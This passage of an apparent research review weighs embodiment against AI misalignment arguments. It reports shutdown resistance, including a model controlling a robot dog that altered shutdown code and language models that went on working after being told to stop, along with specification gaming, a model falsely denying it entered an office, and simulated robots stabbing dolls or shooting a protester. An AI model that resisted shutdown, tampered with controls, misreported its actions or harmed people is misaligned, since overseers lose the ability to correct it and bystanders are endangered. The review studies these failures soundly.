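Even an agent whose own distress is really coupled to another's may fail to help. Wyrick (2025), in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, trained small networks on a cooperative game about a frog and a toad. When the networks were a suitable size and had some coupling between self and other, they formed shared internal patterns for their own distress and their partner's, and these patterns supported helping. But Wyrick also points out that a person overwhelmed by somebody else's pain may try to relieve their own discomfort instead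 of helping. A machine could do this by looking away, or by making people look happy.

### Set points written in a prompt

Language models have no needs, but developers can ask them to look after something that does. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) told two models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, to keep a quantity near its target while random changes moved it up and down. At each step, the model chose how much to add and earned 1 point for every unit added. Once the quantity was more than 10 units from the target, the model lost 10 points for every unit of distance. Each model had ten trials of 100 steps and could see its full record of actions and rewards.

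Both models mostly succeeded with one quantity. With two independent quantities, they often did well for a while and then let one of them grow uncontrollably. In the most extreme published run, GPT-4o mini began adding 15 units to one quantity, then 20, then 25, and was adding 325 by step 99. At that step, it gained 325 points for consumption and lost nearly 110,000 for the excess. The quantity finished 10,978 above its target of 100.

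This behaviour resembles that of the runaway optimiser in the classic argument, but it probably has a different cause. An agent pursuing a high score, or even just a secure reserve, would have stopped, because the excess was ruining its score and gave it no protection. Pihlakas and Kuriakose consider whether the models began to copy the pattern of their own earlier actions, which would fit the steady increases of five. They also suggest that models may fall back on maximising when they lose track of a task.

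Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose runs that illustrated the failures and didn't report how often each failure occurred. Both models are also well behind those in use in late 2026. The results do show that telling a system to respect a limit isn't the same as giving it a need with a limit, so describing homeostasis in a prompt may not bring its benefits.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose also distinguish biological goals, which usually have a set point, from instrumental ones such as wealth, where more is always better but each addition matters less. The food and the reserve in the earlier example differ in the same way. In a test of instrumental goals, models could divide up to 10 units between two growing totals at each step, and dividing them evenly scored highest. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave everything to the first total from step 11 on and finished with 1,076 in one and 154 in the other.

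### Drives without intelligence

Omohundro and Bostrom expected intelligence to produce a drive to survive, but in living things the drive came before intelligence. *Modelling the Threat from AI* (Hossaini, 2025, in the journal *Organisms*) argues that AI safety researchers should worry less about superintelligence and more about machines that gather energy and reproduce. Hossaini agrees with Jaeger that so far only living things are agents in the full sense. Jaeger found this reassuring, but Hossaini warns that engineers are already working on machines that fuel themselves and on other ways of tying machines to their surroundings.

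One of Hossaini's examples is a crude robot from 1998 that used a simple neural network to learn to avoid obstacles and identify objects. He says that if such a machine could build its own replacements, it could do widespread harm without being intelligent, like zebra mussels or smallpox. Smallpox is an odd choice because, by his own account, viruses aren't alive, though it still does harm.

Hossaini proposes engineering standards that would stop machines from taking energy directly from their environment, audits of energy use to detect unexpected agents, and containment methods borrowed from epidemiology. He thinks such agents might already be living on the internet, but gives no evidence for this. The limit on taking energy is the most practical of these ideas, because engineers can check whether a design meets it without deciding whether the machine has goals.

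*Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026) showed on a very small scale how a drive can arise without intelligence. In a simulated Petri dish, controllers with at most twenty adjustable numbers took turns steering one body. A controller's internal clock ran twenty times more slowly near food. When its time ran out, a slightly altered copy of a surviving controller replaced it. No controller received a reward or an instruction to find food, but those that stayed near it lasted longer and left more copies.

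In the first world, the winning controllers pushed backwards all the time instead of using the sensor-based steering Shkolnikov had in mind. Together with a weak built-in guidance system, this held the body just inside the feeding area. In the second world this trick no longer worked, and the controllers learned to use their food sensor. They spent between 68 and 86 per cent of their time near food, compared with 67 per cent for a controller Shkolnikov had designed by hand. When Shkolnikov swapped the sensor's left and right, controllers that could no longer change spent less than 1 per cent of their time near food, while populations that could still change recovered.

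The experiment had only three independent runs for each condition, so it shows that this can happen but not how reliably. No controller planned anything, and Shkolnikov says the results don't establish that any individual controller preserves itself. Even so, the results weaken the assumption that a machine must be clever before it can acquire a tendency to persist.

Shkolnikov proposes joining a larger drive of this kind to a language model, so that the drive determines what the system keeps doing and the model works out how. Nobody has tested the combination. A simple tendency to persist would then have all the knowledge and tools of a capable model, and if the system could copy itself, switching off one copy might leave the rest running. Shkolnikov would therefore have separate software control which actions the system may take, so that the drive could never widen its own permissions,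 create new passwords or erase the record of what it had done.

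## Robots whose behaviour comes from body and surroundings

Shkolnikov's backward-pushing controllers stayed near food only because of how the simulated body responded, and nothing in them represented food. Since the 1980s roboticists have built many machines like this, some without a plan and a few without any controller. If a body and its surroundings can produce behaviour that looks purposeful, "optimiser" may describe embodied agents poorly, and the misalignment arguments may apply only to machines whose designers gave them a separately stored goal.

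### Layers in place of a plan

In the mid-1980s most engineers split the control of a mobile robot into three jobs. One system turned sensor readings into a model of the world, a second used the model and a goal to make a plan, and a third carried out the plan. Brooks proposed dividing control into layers instead in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986). Each layer connects sensors to motors and produces a complete behaviour, such as avoiding obstacles. A higher layer can suppress the output of a lower one, but the lower layer keeps running.

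Brooks's robot Allen had three layers. The lowest treated every sonar echo as a push away from whatever caused it. The push weakened with the square of the distance, and the sum of the pushes gave a direction. Allen would sit in the middle of a room until someone came near and then scurry off. The middle layer picked a random heading every ten seconds or so, and the top layer looked for distant places and steered towards them. Allen could cross a room without hitting anything, although no part of it planned a route.

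A later robot, Herbert, wandered around offices taking empty drink cans from people's desks. A laser-based finder drove Herbert until its arm faced a can, but sent the arm no message. The arm started searching when its own behaviours detected that the wheels had stopped, and the hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. If a person held out a can, the hand took it too. An observer would naturally say that Herbert was trying to collect cans, but no part of the program contained that aim. Still, an engineer who found the can detector in the program could have made a good guess at what the robot was for.

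*Intelligence without Representation*, a historical study named after one of Brooks's papers, quotes his complaint that critics misread him as rejecting all internal representation. He allowed partial models of the world but rejected "explicit representations of goals within the machine". In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) also argued that computer design had strongly influenced researchers' ideas about thought, whereas biological intelligence is completely different.

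Toto, a robot from Brooks's laboratory, built a map out of small behaviours, each of which became active when the robot was near a particular landmark. When someone pressed a button to choose a destination, activation spread from that landmark through its neighbours and guided the robot there. Toto had no central planner, but a person could still give it a goal. By the mid-1990s, other roboticists had put a planner back on top of reactive layers like Brooks's so that their robots could reason about goals and resources.

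*Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, argues that robotics is neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research, because operating systems and databases are real environments too, and experiments in them are cheaper. If that is right, much of a software agent's behaviour can also come from its surroundings.

### Walking with very little control

Unlike Allen, a passive dynamic walker has no controller. It is made of solid parts and joints, and it walks stably down a gentle slope powered only by gravity. *Efficient Bipedal Robots Based on Passive-Dynamic Walkers* (Collins, Ruina and colleagues, 2005) presents three robots based on such machines. The robots were built at Cornell, Delft and MIT, with enough added power to walk on level ground.

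Engineers compare walkers by their cost of transport, which is the energy used divided by weight times distance. According to the *Supporting Online Material* for the paper (2005), the Cornell robot weighed 12.7 kilograms, or about 125 newtons, and used 11 watts at 0.4 metres a second. Its cost of transport was therefore 11/(125 × 0.4), or roughly 0.2, about the same as a person's. The table compares it with the Delft robot and with Honda's humanoid Asimo, which used motors to control its joints throughout each step.

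| Walker | Cost, counting all energy | Cost, counting mechanical work only |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Cornell robot | 0.2 | 0.055 |
| Delft robot | 5.3 | 0.08 |
| Asimo (rough estimate) | 3.2 | 1.6 |

On these figures, Asimo used 16 times as much energy as a person, for its weight. Scientific American put the figure at about ten times, and quoted Andy Ruina of Cornell as saying that in other robots "the motors are fighting themselves". But a passive design doesn't guarantee low total energy use. The Delft robot lost most of its energy in reducing the pressure of the gas that drove its artificial muscles. The MIT robot scored 10.5 on the same measure, well above Asimo, because it was light and slow but carried a powerful computer.

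The Cornell robot's program had 68 lines of code. While a leg swung forward, every motor was off. When switches under that foot detected that it was about to land, the program released a spring in the other ankle to push off. The robot took in only about seven bits of information per step from its environment. This simplicity limited the robot to walking forward. Even at its best tuning, it walked successfully on only about 30 per cent of attempts, and only one of the foot designs the builders tried worked.

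The MIT robot could walk down a ramp before it had learned anything, when its control program produced zero for every input, but on flat ground it ran out of energy. A learning program then adjusted the ankle commands to reduce a penalty that grew with the square of the robot's deviation from a target. Within minutes the robot walked more stably than with any controller its builders had managed to design by hand. Its body made the problem easy, but the penalty, which people had chosen, determined what it learned.

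A body can also simplify a controller's task. *Exploring the effects of robotic design on learning and neural control* (2023) suggests that the human foot evolved to cancel slight differences in terrain mechanically, so that the brain doesn't have to adjust the gait to each one. The thesis tests for the same effect in simulated robots that move towards light. With a suitable design, a robot's light readings quickly become the same wherever the experimenter puts the lamp, and the controller needs only one solution. The same training procedure could therefore produce a different controller in a different body.

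### Two sensors, two wheels

The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described the simplest case in his 1984 book *Vehicles*. An imaginary cart has a light sensor on each side at the front and a wheel on each side at the back, and each sensor drives one wheel. Suppose a lamp stands ahead and to the left, so that the left sensor reads 0.8 and the right sensor 0.6. In the first two rows of the table, a wheel's speed in centimetres a second is 10 × its sensor's reading. In the other two rows it is 10 × (1 − the reading), so light slows the wheel.

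| Each sensor drives | Effect of light | Left wheel | Right wheel | What the cart does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The wheel on its own side | Speeds it up | 8 | 6 | Turns away from the lamp |
| The opposite wheel | Speeds it up | 6 | 8 | Turns towards the lamp and rams it |
| The wheel on its own side | Slows it down | 2 | 4 | Turns towards the lamp and stops near it |
| The opposite wheel | Slows it down | 4 | 2 | Turns away and speeds up as it leaves |

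If the wheels are 10 centimetres apart, a difference of 2 centimetres a second between their speeds turns the cart by about 11 degrees a second. The first two rows use the same rule for setting a wheel's speed. A programmer who read only that rule could not tell whether the cart would turn away from the lamp or crash into it, because that depends on which sensor is wired to which wheel.

A goal can therefore belong to the whole loop of controller, body and surroundings. Someone who inspects only the controller may miss it, and a change to the body may change the goal even if the program stays the same. What a piece of software achieves can also depend on its surroundings. A program that deletes every file in the folder it is connected to is useful if the folder holds temporary files, but destroys an archive if connected to one.

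*Online adaptation in robots as biological development provides phenotypic plasticity* (Braccini, Roli and Kauffman, 2020) describes robots that learn to move about without collisions. Each robot has a control network whose parts are each either on or off, and it learns by changing only how its proximity sensors feed into that network. The network's structure never changes, so an inspector who compared it before and after the learning would find no difference.

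Evolved controllers can rely on the loop between movement and sensing in less obvious ways. In *Embodiment Enables Non-Predictive Ways of Coping with Self-Caused Sensory Stimuli* (2022), a simulated robot with an evolved controller drives backwards until it passes the light on its right. The sudden rise in its right sensor's reading makes it drive forwards, and when the reading fades it reverses towards the light again. Each movement causes the reading that triggers the next, and the robot ends up circling close to the lamp. The goal was hard to see in the controller alone, but it became clear once the researchers looked at the movements and sensor readings together, and they could then summarise the strategy as a short program.

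### Swapping left and right

If someone swaps the left and right sensors of a Braitenberg cart that approaches lamps, it steers away from lamps from then on. Di Paolo's *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* (2000) presented a simulated robot that could recover from such a swap. Each artificial neuron in its controller had a normal range of activity. A neuron's connections changed only when its activity left that range, and they kept changing until it returned.

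Di Paolo evolved the robots by selecting those that approached a series of lights over long periods while keeping their neurons in range. He then swapped left and right. The robots stopped finding the lights, which in most cases pushed neurons out of range and triggered changes in the connections between them. After a long time the robots approached lights again, although they had never experienced a swap during evolution. They also adapted to large changes in the strength of their sensors and motors.

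As a simpler example, suppose a Braitenberg cart picks straight or crossed wiring at random whenever its light readings stay low for a minute. If someone swaps its left and right sensors, it drives away from the light and the readings drop. Each random pick is right half the time, so the cart needs two picks on average. It can recover without diagnosing the fault, because it keeps rewiring until its readings rise again.

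Di Paolo's robot, however, monitored its own neurons, not the light. Evolution had linked calm neurons with light-seeking, but after a disruption the connections could in principle settle into a pattern that kept the neurons calm in the dark. Iizuka and Di Paolo (2007), in *Toward Spinozist Robotics*, say that the original behaviour will "very likely, though not necessarily" return. Alignment researchers would recognise this problem, in which evolution had rewarded both light-seeking and calm neurons, but after a disruption only the neurons' activity controlled how the connections changed.

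Iizuka and Di Paolo extended the design to study preferences. Their simulated agent had two separate ranges of normal neural activity, and evolution linked one range to approaching light A and the other to approaching light B. The agent would keep to one light and ignore the other, then at some point switch. They conclude that a preference is a constraint on behaviour that the behaviour itself helps to shape, and that it isn't located anywhere in the agent's architecture. However, they had put both ranges into the design by hand, so anyone who knew the design would know which two preferences to expect. They also concede that the model falls well short of human preferences, which mix habits, needs and culture.

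Some enactivists think that even the robot that recovers its sight is too simple. According to *Enaction-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2014), returning the sensors to their original positions should in theory return the network to its original state, so the robot would have learned nothing from the experience. For an engineer who has to correct a robot's mistakes, however, this return to an earlier state is convenient. Di Paolo himself revisited these models in *Robotics Inspired in the Organism* (2010). He argued that autonomy, which he defined as operational closure, is what makes a robot's interactions with the world meaningful.

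### How far a goal depends on the body

Engineers can measure how much of a goal lies outside the controller by changing the body and observing the robot's behaviour. If they swap the sensors, the simple cart does the opposite of what it did before, and Di Paolo's robot recovers slowly. A planning robot that tracked its distance from the lamp would soon detect that it was moving the wrong way and reverse its commands. It would reach the lamp with either wiring, so an inspector could learn most of what mattered by examining the planner.

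This limits what the robots in this section can show about AI risk. The misalignment arguments concern systems that work around obstacles, including changes to their own hardware. The better a system is at that, the less its goal depends on a particular body. Goals spread across the loop between body and surroundings are most typical of machines that can fail when a single wire is swapped, and Bostrom and Russell are not worried about those machines.

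But the body may still matter to a capable planner, because sensors can define its goal as well as help it reach that goal. If the planner aims for a high reading on its light sensor, and someone replaces the sensor with one that responds to heat, the same program will make the robot look for heaters as skilfully as it looked for lights. An inspection would therefore need to cover the sensors as well as the program, and it would be sensible to repeat it after every change of hardware.

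### Goals that designers write and goals that develop

In a 2007 survey of artificial cognitive systems, David Vernon, Giorgio Metta and Giulio Sandini sorted designs into two main families, cognitivist and emergent, and also described hybrids. In cognitivist designs, thinking means manipulating symbols that represent the world. The designer largely decides what the symbols mean, and the body makes no essential difference. In emergent designs, a system organises itself by interacting with its surroundings, so what it knows depends on its body and its history.

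This difference affects how people can give a machine a goal. In a cognitivist design, the goal is written in the same language as the rest of the machine's knowledge, and replacing it is like typing a new address into Russell's self-driving car. An emergent design may have no place to enter a goal. Its developers can choose the body, the environment, the learning rule and what counts as success, and then see what develops. This supports the embodied researchers' doubt that general intelligence comes with a separate input for goals.

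This is a problem for safety, however, because developers who can influence a goal only indirectly are more likely to end up with one they didn't intend, and will find it harder to replace. Brooks admitted that designers can't be sure in advance that a set of simple behaviours will combine as they hope, and in 1990 he listed combining more than about a dozen as an unsolved problem. Iizuka and Di Paolo suggest that when an agent strays from its assigned task into a behaviour it has chosen, this may be a sign of greater autonomy, but for the robot's owner it may equally be a sign of misalignment.

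Modern machine learning doesn't fit neatly into either family. A neural network's abilities come from training rather than from symbols written by hand. But training can produce a network that takes instructions as input, as in robots that act on commands from a language model. Such a network has acquired something like a cognitivist system's slot for goals by emergent means, although what it does with an instruction still depends on its training.

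### Where the scores come in

Several robots that supposedly show behaviour without optimisation got their abilities through a process guided by a score. Di Paolo's robot evolved under a fitness function, a formula that rates each candidate so that the better ones leave more copies. The MIT walker learned by reducing a penalty score. Artificial evolution also produced the robot that circles the light. In *Evolutionary Robotics*, Harvey, Di Paolo and colleagues (2005) present this evolutionary method, which combines neural networks, behaviour-based robotics and evolutionary algorithms, as a scientific tool for studying minimal models of cognition.

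This doesn't make the robots optimisers of those scores. A fitness function is used to select from a population during evolution, and the finished robot doesn't use it. The robot's later behaviour may differ from what the score rewarded, as it would if Di Paolo's robot kept its neural activity stable but stayed away from the light. Both defenders of the misalignment arguments and their embodied critics can use this point, because it distinguishes the measure developers choose from what the trained system does.

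A system is an optimiser if it steers the world reliably, whether or not it contains a goal. Herbert is a weak optimiser of the number of cans removed from desks. A passive walker barely qualifies. It recovers its gait after a small disturbance, but it stops at the bottom of the slope and can't look for another. So embodied agents can be optimisers, to very different degrees, wherever the goal is located.

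The separate arguments assume abilities that these robots lack. Instrumental convergence applies only to an agent that can recognise what would help it, and neither Herbert nor Di Paolo's robot can represent an off-switch, let alone someone who intends to use it. Russell's argument about omitted values applies only to a machine capable enough to find harmful ways of raising its score. The robots' lack of these abilities is a better reason not to fear them than the absence of a written goal. A larger machine built on the same principles could still hurt someone by accident.

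Most researchers who train robot controllers today use either reinforcement learning, where they write a reward, often for practice in simulation, or imitation learning, where they record people performing the task and train the controller to copy them. A demonstration gives the controller an outside standard, even though it doesn't state a goal. Little of current practice therefore fits Brooks's hope of doing without explicit goals, though his reactive layers remain useful for jobs such as avoiding collisions.

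The older ideas are more relevant to what happens after training. Baldini (2026), in *Online Adaptation of Autonomous Robots*, observes that robots still work mainly in industry and other highly controlled places because they can't deal with the unexpected. He proposes letting them modify their own behaviour as they work. *Why Evolve When You Can Adapt?* (2025) tried this on a robot with an evolved controller whose connections could change in response to the surrounding light. The method showed promise in dim light. In bright light, which was already familiar to the robot, adaptation offered little benefit, and when the connections changed too quickly, the robot immediately turned left and got stuck near a wall. So a controller that had passed its tests in bright light could later fail there because it had kept learning.

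## Misaligned behaviour in robots and simulated bodies

The misalignment arguments predict a machine that does very well at something its makers didn't want, which is different from a robot that fails at its task by getting stuck near a wall. One form of the predicted behaviour is specification gaming, in which a system earns a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. Specification gaming doesn't require a brilliant planner, and simulated bodies were already doing it in the 1990s.

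### Towers that fell over

In 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures by selecting those that moved fastest across the ground. He hoped for legs that walked or bodies that wriggled. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018), a collection of such stories, reports that evolution produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over. A 20-metre tower that falls flat moves its centre of mass about 10 metres, which over a ten-second trial averages 1 metre a second, not far below walking pace. Sims prevented this by letting each creature settle before he started measuring.

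The simulator modelled falling correctly, so a real tower would also topple and earn the same score. Building the creatures out of steel would not have fixed the problem. Other exploits depend on errors in the simulation. In another of the stories, programs evolved to brake a landing aircraft applied a force so large that the number overflowed. The simulator recorded the force as zero, which counted as a perfectly gentle landing. On a real runway, the same programs would have wrecked the aircraft and received a poor score.

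In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand using the judgements of people who watched short clips of it. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. A physical robot could learn the same behaviour, because the problem was the judges' limited view, and a real hand can also block a camera. The researchers added visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

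Evolution and training produced the towers and the hand by trying many variations and keeping the ones that scored well. Neither system planned to fool anybody. The scores left out walking and grasping, so both cases support a small version of Russell's argument about omitted values. They are not evidence for instrumental convergence, which requires an agent that can recognise what would help it.

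### A robot dog and a red button

In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model controlled a robot dog, seeing through its camera and issuing movement commands. Its task was to patrol a room containing a big red button labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN", which would shut the dog down at its next action. When the model saw a person press the button, it sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown, for example by altering the code responsible. This happened in 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown made resistance less common, but the model still resisted in some simulated trials.

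Ten trials are too few to show that a real body makes a model more docile, even though the figure for the physical robot was lower. The 95 per cent confidence interval for 3 in 10 runs from about 7 to 65 per cent, which contains the whole interval for 52 in 100, about 42 to 62 per cent. If the physical robot's true rate were 52 per cent, ten trials would still produce three or fewer cases of resistance about one time in seven.

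The test shows that Russell's coffee robot is no longer purely imaginary. A model controlling a real machine detected that someone was about to end its task and interfered. But the dog's body contributed little beyond a view of the button, because the model interfered by altering code. A dog that hid to avoid being shut down would have been a better example of embodied resistance. The model could interfere because the shutdown depended on software it could alter, which engineers can avoid by having the button cut the power directly.

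### A drive to survive or an unclear order

Palisade had already found similar behaviour in a text-only test. A model works through a list of maths problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, it is told that its next request will shut it down. It counts as resisting if it still answers further problems. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models.

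*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown 88 to 95 per cent of the time. When the user's message told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when the instruction said that shutdown took priority over everything else.

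Yet the highest rate in the journal paper, 97 per cent, occurred despite an explicit instruction not to interfere. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* also attributes this figure to Grok 4, and reports that its rate was 93 per cent before Palisade strengthened the wording. A firm instruction gave 2 per cent in one case and 97 per cent in the other, most likely because of where it was placed. Schlatter and colleagues found that models were less likely to obey the instruction in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, than in the user's message. This surprised them, and it is awkward for developers, who often put their safety rules in the system prompt.

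Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* argues that ambiguous instructions, rather than self-preservation, explain the behaviour. The company's interpretability team built its own version of the maths test for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It counted a trial as compliant only if the model ran the shutdown command immediately, so pausing to save its answers counted as a failure. Each row of the table covers 1,000 trials.

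| Instructions to the model | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| No advance word about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown may come, and the model must allow it | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shut down, but only after finishing the task | 100% |

With the clearer instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all of their 500 trials. When Gemini failed to comply despite a warning, its written reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress, and often raised the possibility that the shutdown was part of the puzzle. The team concludes that unclear instructions caused the behaviour. It considers this a risk of accidents rather than misalignment, a term it uses for a model pursuing its own agenda. It also acknowledges that resistance could return in a modified version of the test.

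These results are strong evidence against a survival instinct, which should have appeared when the model learned that a newer one would replace it. They fit instrumental convergence much better. The coffee robot has a reason to protect its off switch only until the coffee arrives, and Gemini likewise stopped resisting once its task was done.

A reader made a similar point in the comments on the team's report, suggesting that the model may see that avoiding shutdown would help with its task but care more about following a clear order. A team member replied that a model that avoids shutdown because it would interrupt the task is different from one that training has given a general tendency to preserve itself, and that the test shows at most the first. The reader answered that avoiding shutdown to finish a task was what people had been worried about all along.

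The reader is right that the classic argument never required a machine to value survival for its own sake. But the test reveals little about how strong the tendency is, as the team says. A model that yields to one clear sentence in all of a thousand trials shows little resistance, and when a model is told to finish a task, finishing it could be a reasonable interpretation of what the user wants.

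Thorstad adds that nothing harmful depended on the maths problems, that a single study of one task can't support broad conclusions, and that the trouble came mostly from one of the thirteen models. The robot dog test partly addresses the complaint about a single task, although the same organisation ran both tests. The argument for catastrophe concerns situations in which shutting a model down would prevent a disaster, and none of this evidence comes from such a situation.

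Unclear orders may also explain the dog's behaviour, since an order to patrol conflicts with a shutdown much as an order to solve problems does. Some simulated dogs resisted even when the instructions explicitly allowed shutdown. But when Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clarified wording from the maths test, it worked less well than Google DeepMind's own wording, so the dog might have complied with a better-written order.

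### Knowing better and doing it anyway

Robot studies from later in 2026 used stronger models but mostly tested whether a model carries out a harmful request. In September the group Robocurve published RoboHarm, a benchmark in which three models controlled real two-armed robots and received five kinds of dangerous instruction. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) counts 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of which came from one model refusing one task. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refused 2 of its 100 instructions and carried out 60, including 17 of the 20 instructions to stab a baby doll.

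Grover (2026), in *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, tested the obvious explanation, that the model didn't understand what it was doing, using GPT-6 Astra and a cheap robot arm. The instructions were to put a knife in a toy basket, chocolate on a cat's platter, and loose vitamin tablets in a children's snack bowl. At each step the model received pictures from two cameras and returned one movement. It could also give up, but its instructions allowed this only when a goal was impossible to achieve.

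The model attempted the harmful task in all 15 trials and completed it in 4, failing in the other 11 because it handled the arm badly. Grover then showed the same model the pictures from the start of each trial and asked whether it would carry out the instruction. It declined all 15 times and named the danger each time. It agreed to all 15 harmless requests, such as putting the knife on a cutting board, so it wasn't simply refusing everything.

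While controlling the arm, the model mentioned the harm in only 3 of 464 steps, each time in the first step of a trial, and then went back to planning the movement. In one trial it noted that it should make sure no cats were around, but it never checked. Nearly all the caution it expressed was about the arm's motion, such as lifting the gripper to avoid dragging the blade.

The robot arm's behaviour closely fits Russell's reply to Brooks that a machine may understand the trouble it causes even if avoiding that trouble isn't part of its objective. It was instructed to work towards the user's goal and told that a scorer would judge its success, and its instructions mentioned safety only as a limit on movement. The result also weakens the reassurance Thorstad drew from GPT-4o's sensible answer about curing cancer, because here a model gave sensible answers and then reached for the knife.

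However, the model was obeying instructions, not pursuing a plan of its own. Nor does the body explain why it refused more often when asked than when acting, since it had the same pictures in both cases and only the question changed. Grover concedes that asking a model whether it would do something prompts it to think about safety, and didn't try adding a safety reminder to the arm's instructions. With 15 trials on each side, the true refusal rate could be as high as 20 per cent when acting and as low as 80 per cent when asked, which would still leave a gap of 60 percentage points.

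Models can also misunderstand their surroundings more when they control a robot than when they respond to a written description. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) gave five Claude models six everyday situations, both as written descriptions and with a simulated robot to control. The models nearly always behaved well in the written versions. With the robot, they often misread their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. A confused model might do that without any harmful aim. In 62 of 100 simulations, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office when it knew or suspected that it had, which is harder to explain as confusion. The researchers designed the situations to bring out failures, so these rates should not be expected in ordinary use.

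In the case most like the classic argument, a model shot someone who was in the way of its task. Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026), in *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, gave each model a simulated delivery robot with a gun and told it only to deliver a package. When a protester blocked the warehouse entrance, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 shot the protester in 21 of 30 runs and went on with the delivery. In another scene, a man was beating a warehouse worker, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon shot the attacker in 20 of 30 runs. That shooting had nothing to do with the package, so single-minded pursuit of the delivery can't explain it.

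A scene with a gun and a blocked door is also a rather leading test, and a model may treat it as a video game. But Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone. All five models had the same simulated body and gun, so the difference must come from the models. Thirty runs without a shooting don't show that a model is safe enough for a delivery service, because the true rate in that scene could still be as high as about 12 per cent.

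### Whether a steered robot counts as embodied

An enactivist can reply that none of these machines is embodied in the relevant sense. The model controlling the dog doesn't produce or repair itself or the dog. A flat battery doesn't harm the model, which may later steer a robot arm or correct an essay instead. By Froese and Ziemke's standard, the dog has no goals of its own, so its behaviour can't show how an agent with a body and needs would behave.

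This is a fair use of the enactivist definition, but if the dog's controller isn't embodied, then a system with no needs has acted to keep itself running. Heylighen's remark about the electricity supply gave us no reason to expect that. The enactivist can say that the controller did so only to complete a patrol that people had ordered. Bostrom and Russell would agree, because their arguments work just as well when people supply the goal.

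A milder version of the reply is that an agent that learned by acting would understand the world differently from a model that learned from text. *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations* (2026) provides some evidence against this. Researchers trained a simulated agent to follow written instructions by moving about, then compared its internal representations of language with those of models trained on text. The agent's representations scored 0.70 to 0.73 for similarity with those of several language models, nearly as high as the language models scored against one another. But the agent learned by copying recorded actions instead of exploring for itself, and it had no needs, so the result need not persuade an enactivist.

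A better test would give the same patrol and shutdown button to four systems: a text-only model, a model steering a simulated robot dog, a model steering a real one, and a robot that has to maintain its own energy and learned to move in its own body. A person would press the button during the patrol in half the trials and after it in the other half. If systems resist shutdown only to finish the task, any of the four that resist should do so only during the patrol. If having needs gives a machine its own reason to stay on, the self-maintaining robot should still resist after the patrol.

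The experimenters would also have to check in every trial that the system had noticed the button and understood it, because a robot that hadn't would look like one that accepted shutdown. They would need nearly 80 trials of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 30 and 52 per cent. That needn't be expensive, since each trial with Grover's arm cost about $2.60.

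Much of the equipment needed to study misaligned behaviour in robots and simulated bodies already exists. In *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), several language models controlled a simulated humanoid, a robotic arm and a real four-legged robot, among others. Their control ranged from direct motor commands to more abstract instructions. Varying the level of control would help such a study, because a model that commands the motors is in a much tighter loop of sensing and movement than one that just tells the robot to walk forward.

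The self-maintaining robot is the hard part, because the homeostatic agents researchers have built so far are far too simple to understand what a shutdown button is for. As a compromise, experimenters could connect a language model to a body whose camera and motors got worse as the battery ran down, and train it to keep the battery charged. A strict enactivist would probably reject this too, because the robot still wouldn't make its own parts. On that view, only a living machine would qualify, and until somebody builds one, the strict view makes no prediction about whether the robots people are building now will resist being switched off.

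## How far an AI without hands depends on people

A machine that resists shutdown still needs somebody to keep the electricity on. People run the power stations, make the chips and repair the cooling systems, so an AI that got rid of them would soon stop working too. Critics who argue this way can grant the AI as much intelligence, and as bad a goal, as anyone likes. Their argument runs:

1. Computers need electricity, cooling, spare parts and repairs.
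2. People supply all of these, and machines can't yet do so without them.
3. A capable AI would know this.
4. So it would have a reason to keep people alive, and if it attacked them anyway, it would lack the means to carry on without them.

### Checkpoints on the way to extinction

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in the magazine Noema by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, gives the most detailed version of this argument. They accept for the sake of argument that somebody will build a superintelligent AI, and they don't call extinction impossible. They write that one species wipes out another by competing with it for resources, hunting or over-consuming it, or changing the environment. Before an AI could do any of these, they argue, people would have to build something hard to overlook, which would give them a chance to intervene.

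- To compete with people for resources, an AI would need mines, shipping, power plants, chip factories and data centres that run without human workers. Until then, people are as fundamental to AI as oxygen-producing plants are to people, and a superintelligence would presumably want to preserve them.
- To kill people directly, it would need control over weapons of mass destruction, which governments would first have to automate.
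- To ruin the environment, it would need a huge expansion of computing, and data centres don't build themselves.

The checkpoints would give people a warning, but someone would still have to act on it. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, doubts that anyone could stop full automation for long. If one American state banned the robots, the work would move to a neighbouring state, and if the United States gave them up, China could end up with a vastly larger industrial base. Companies and governments would therefore have strong reasons to automate the supply chain even if no AI persuaded them to.

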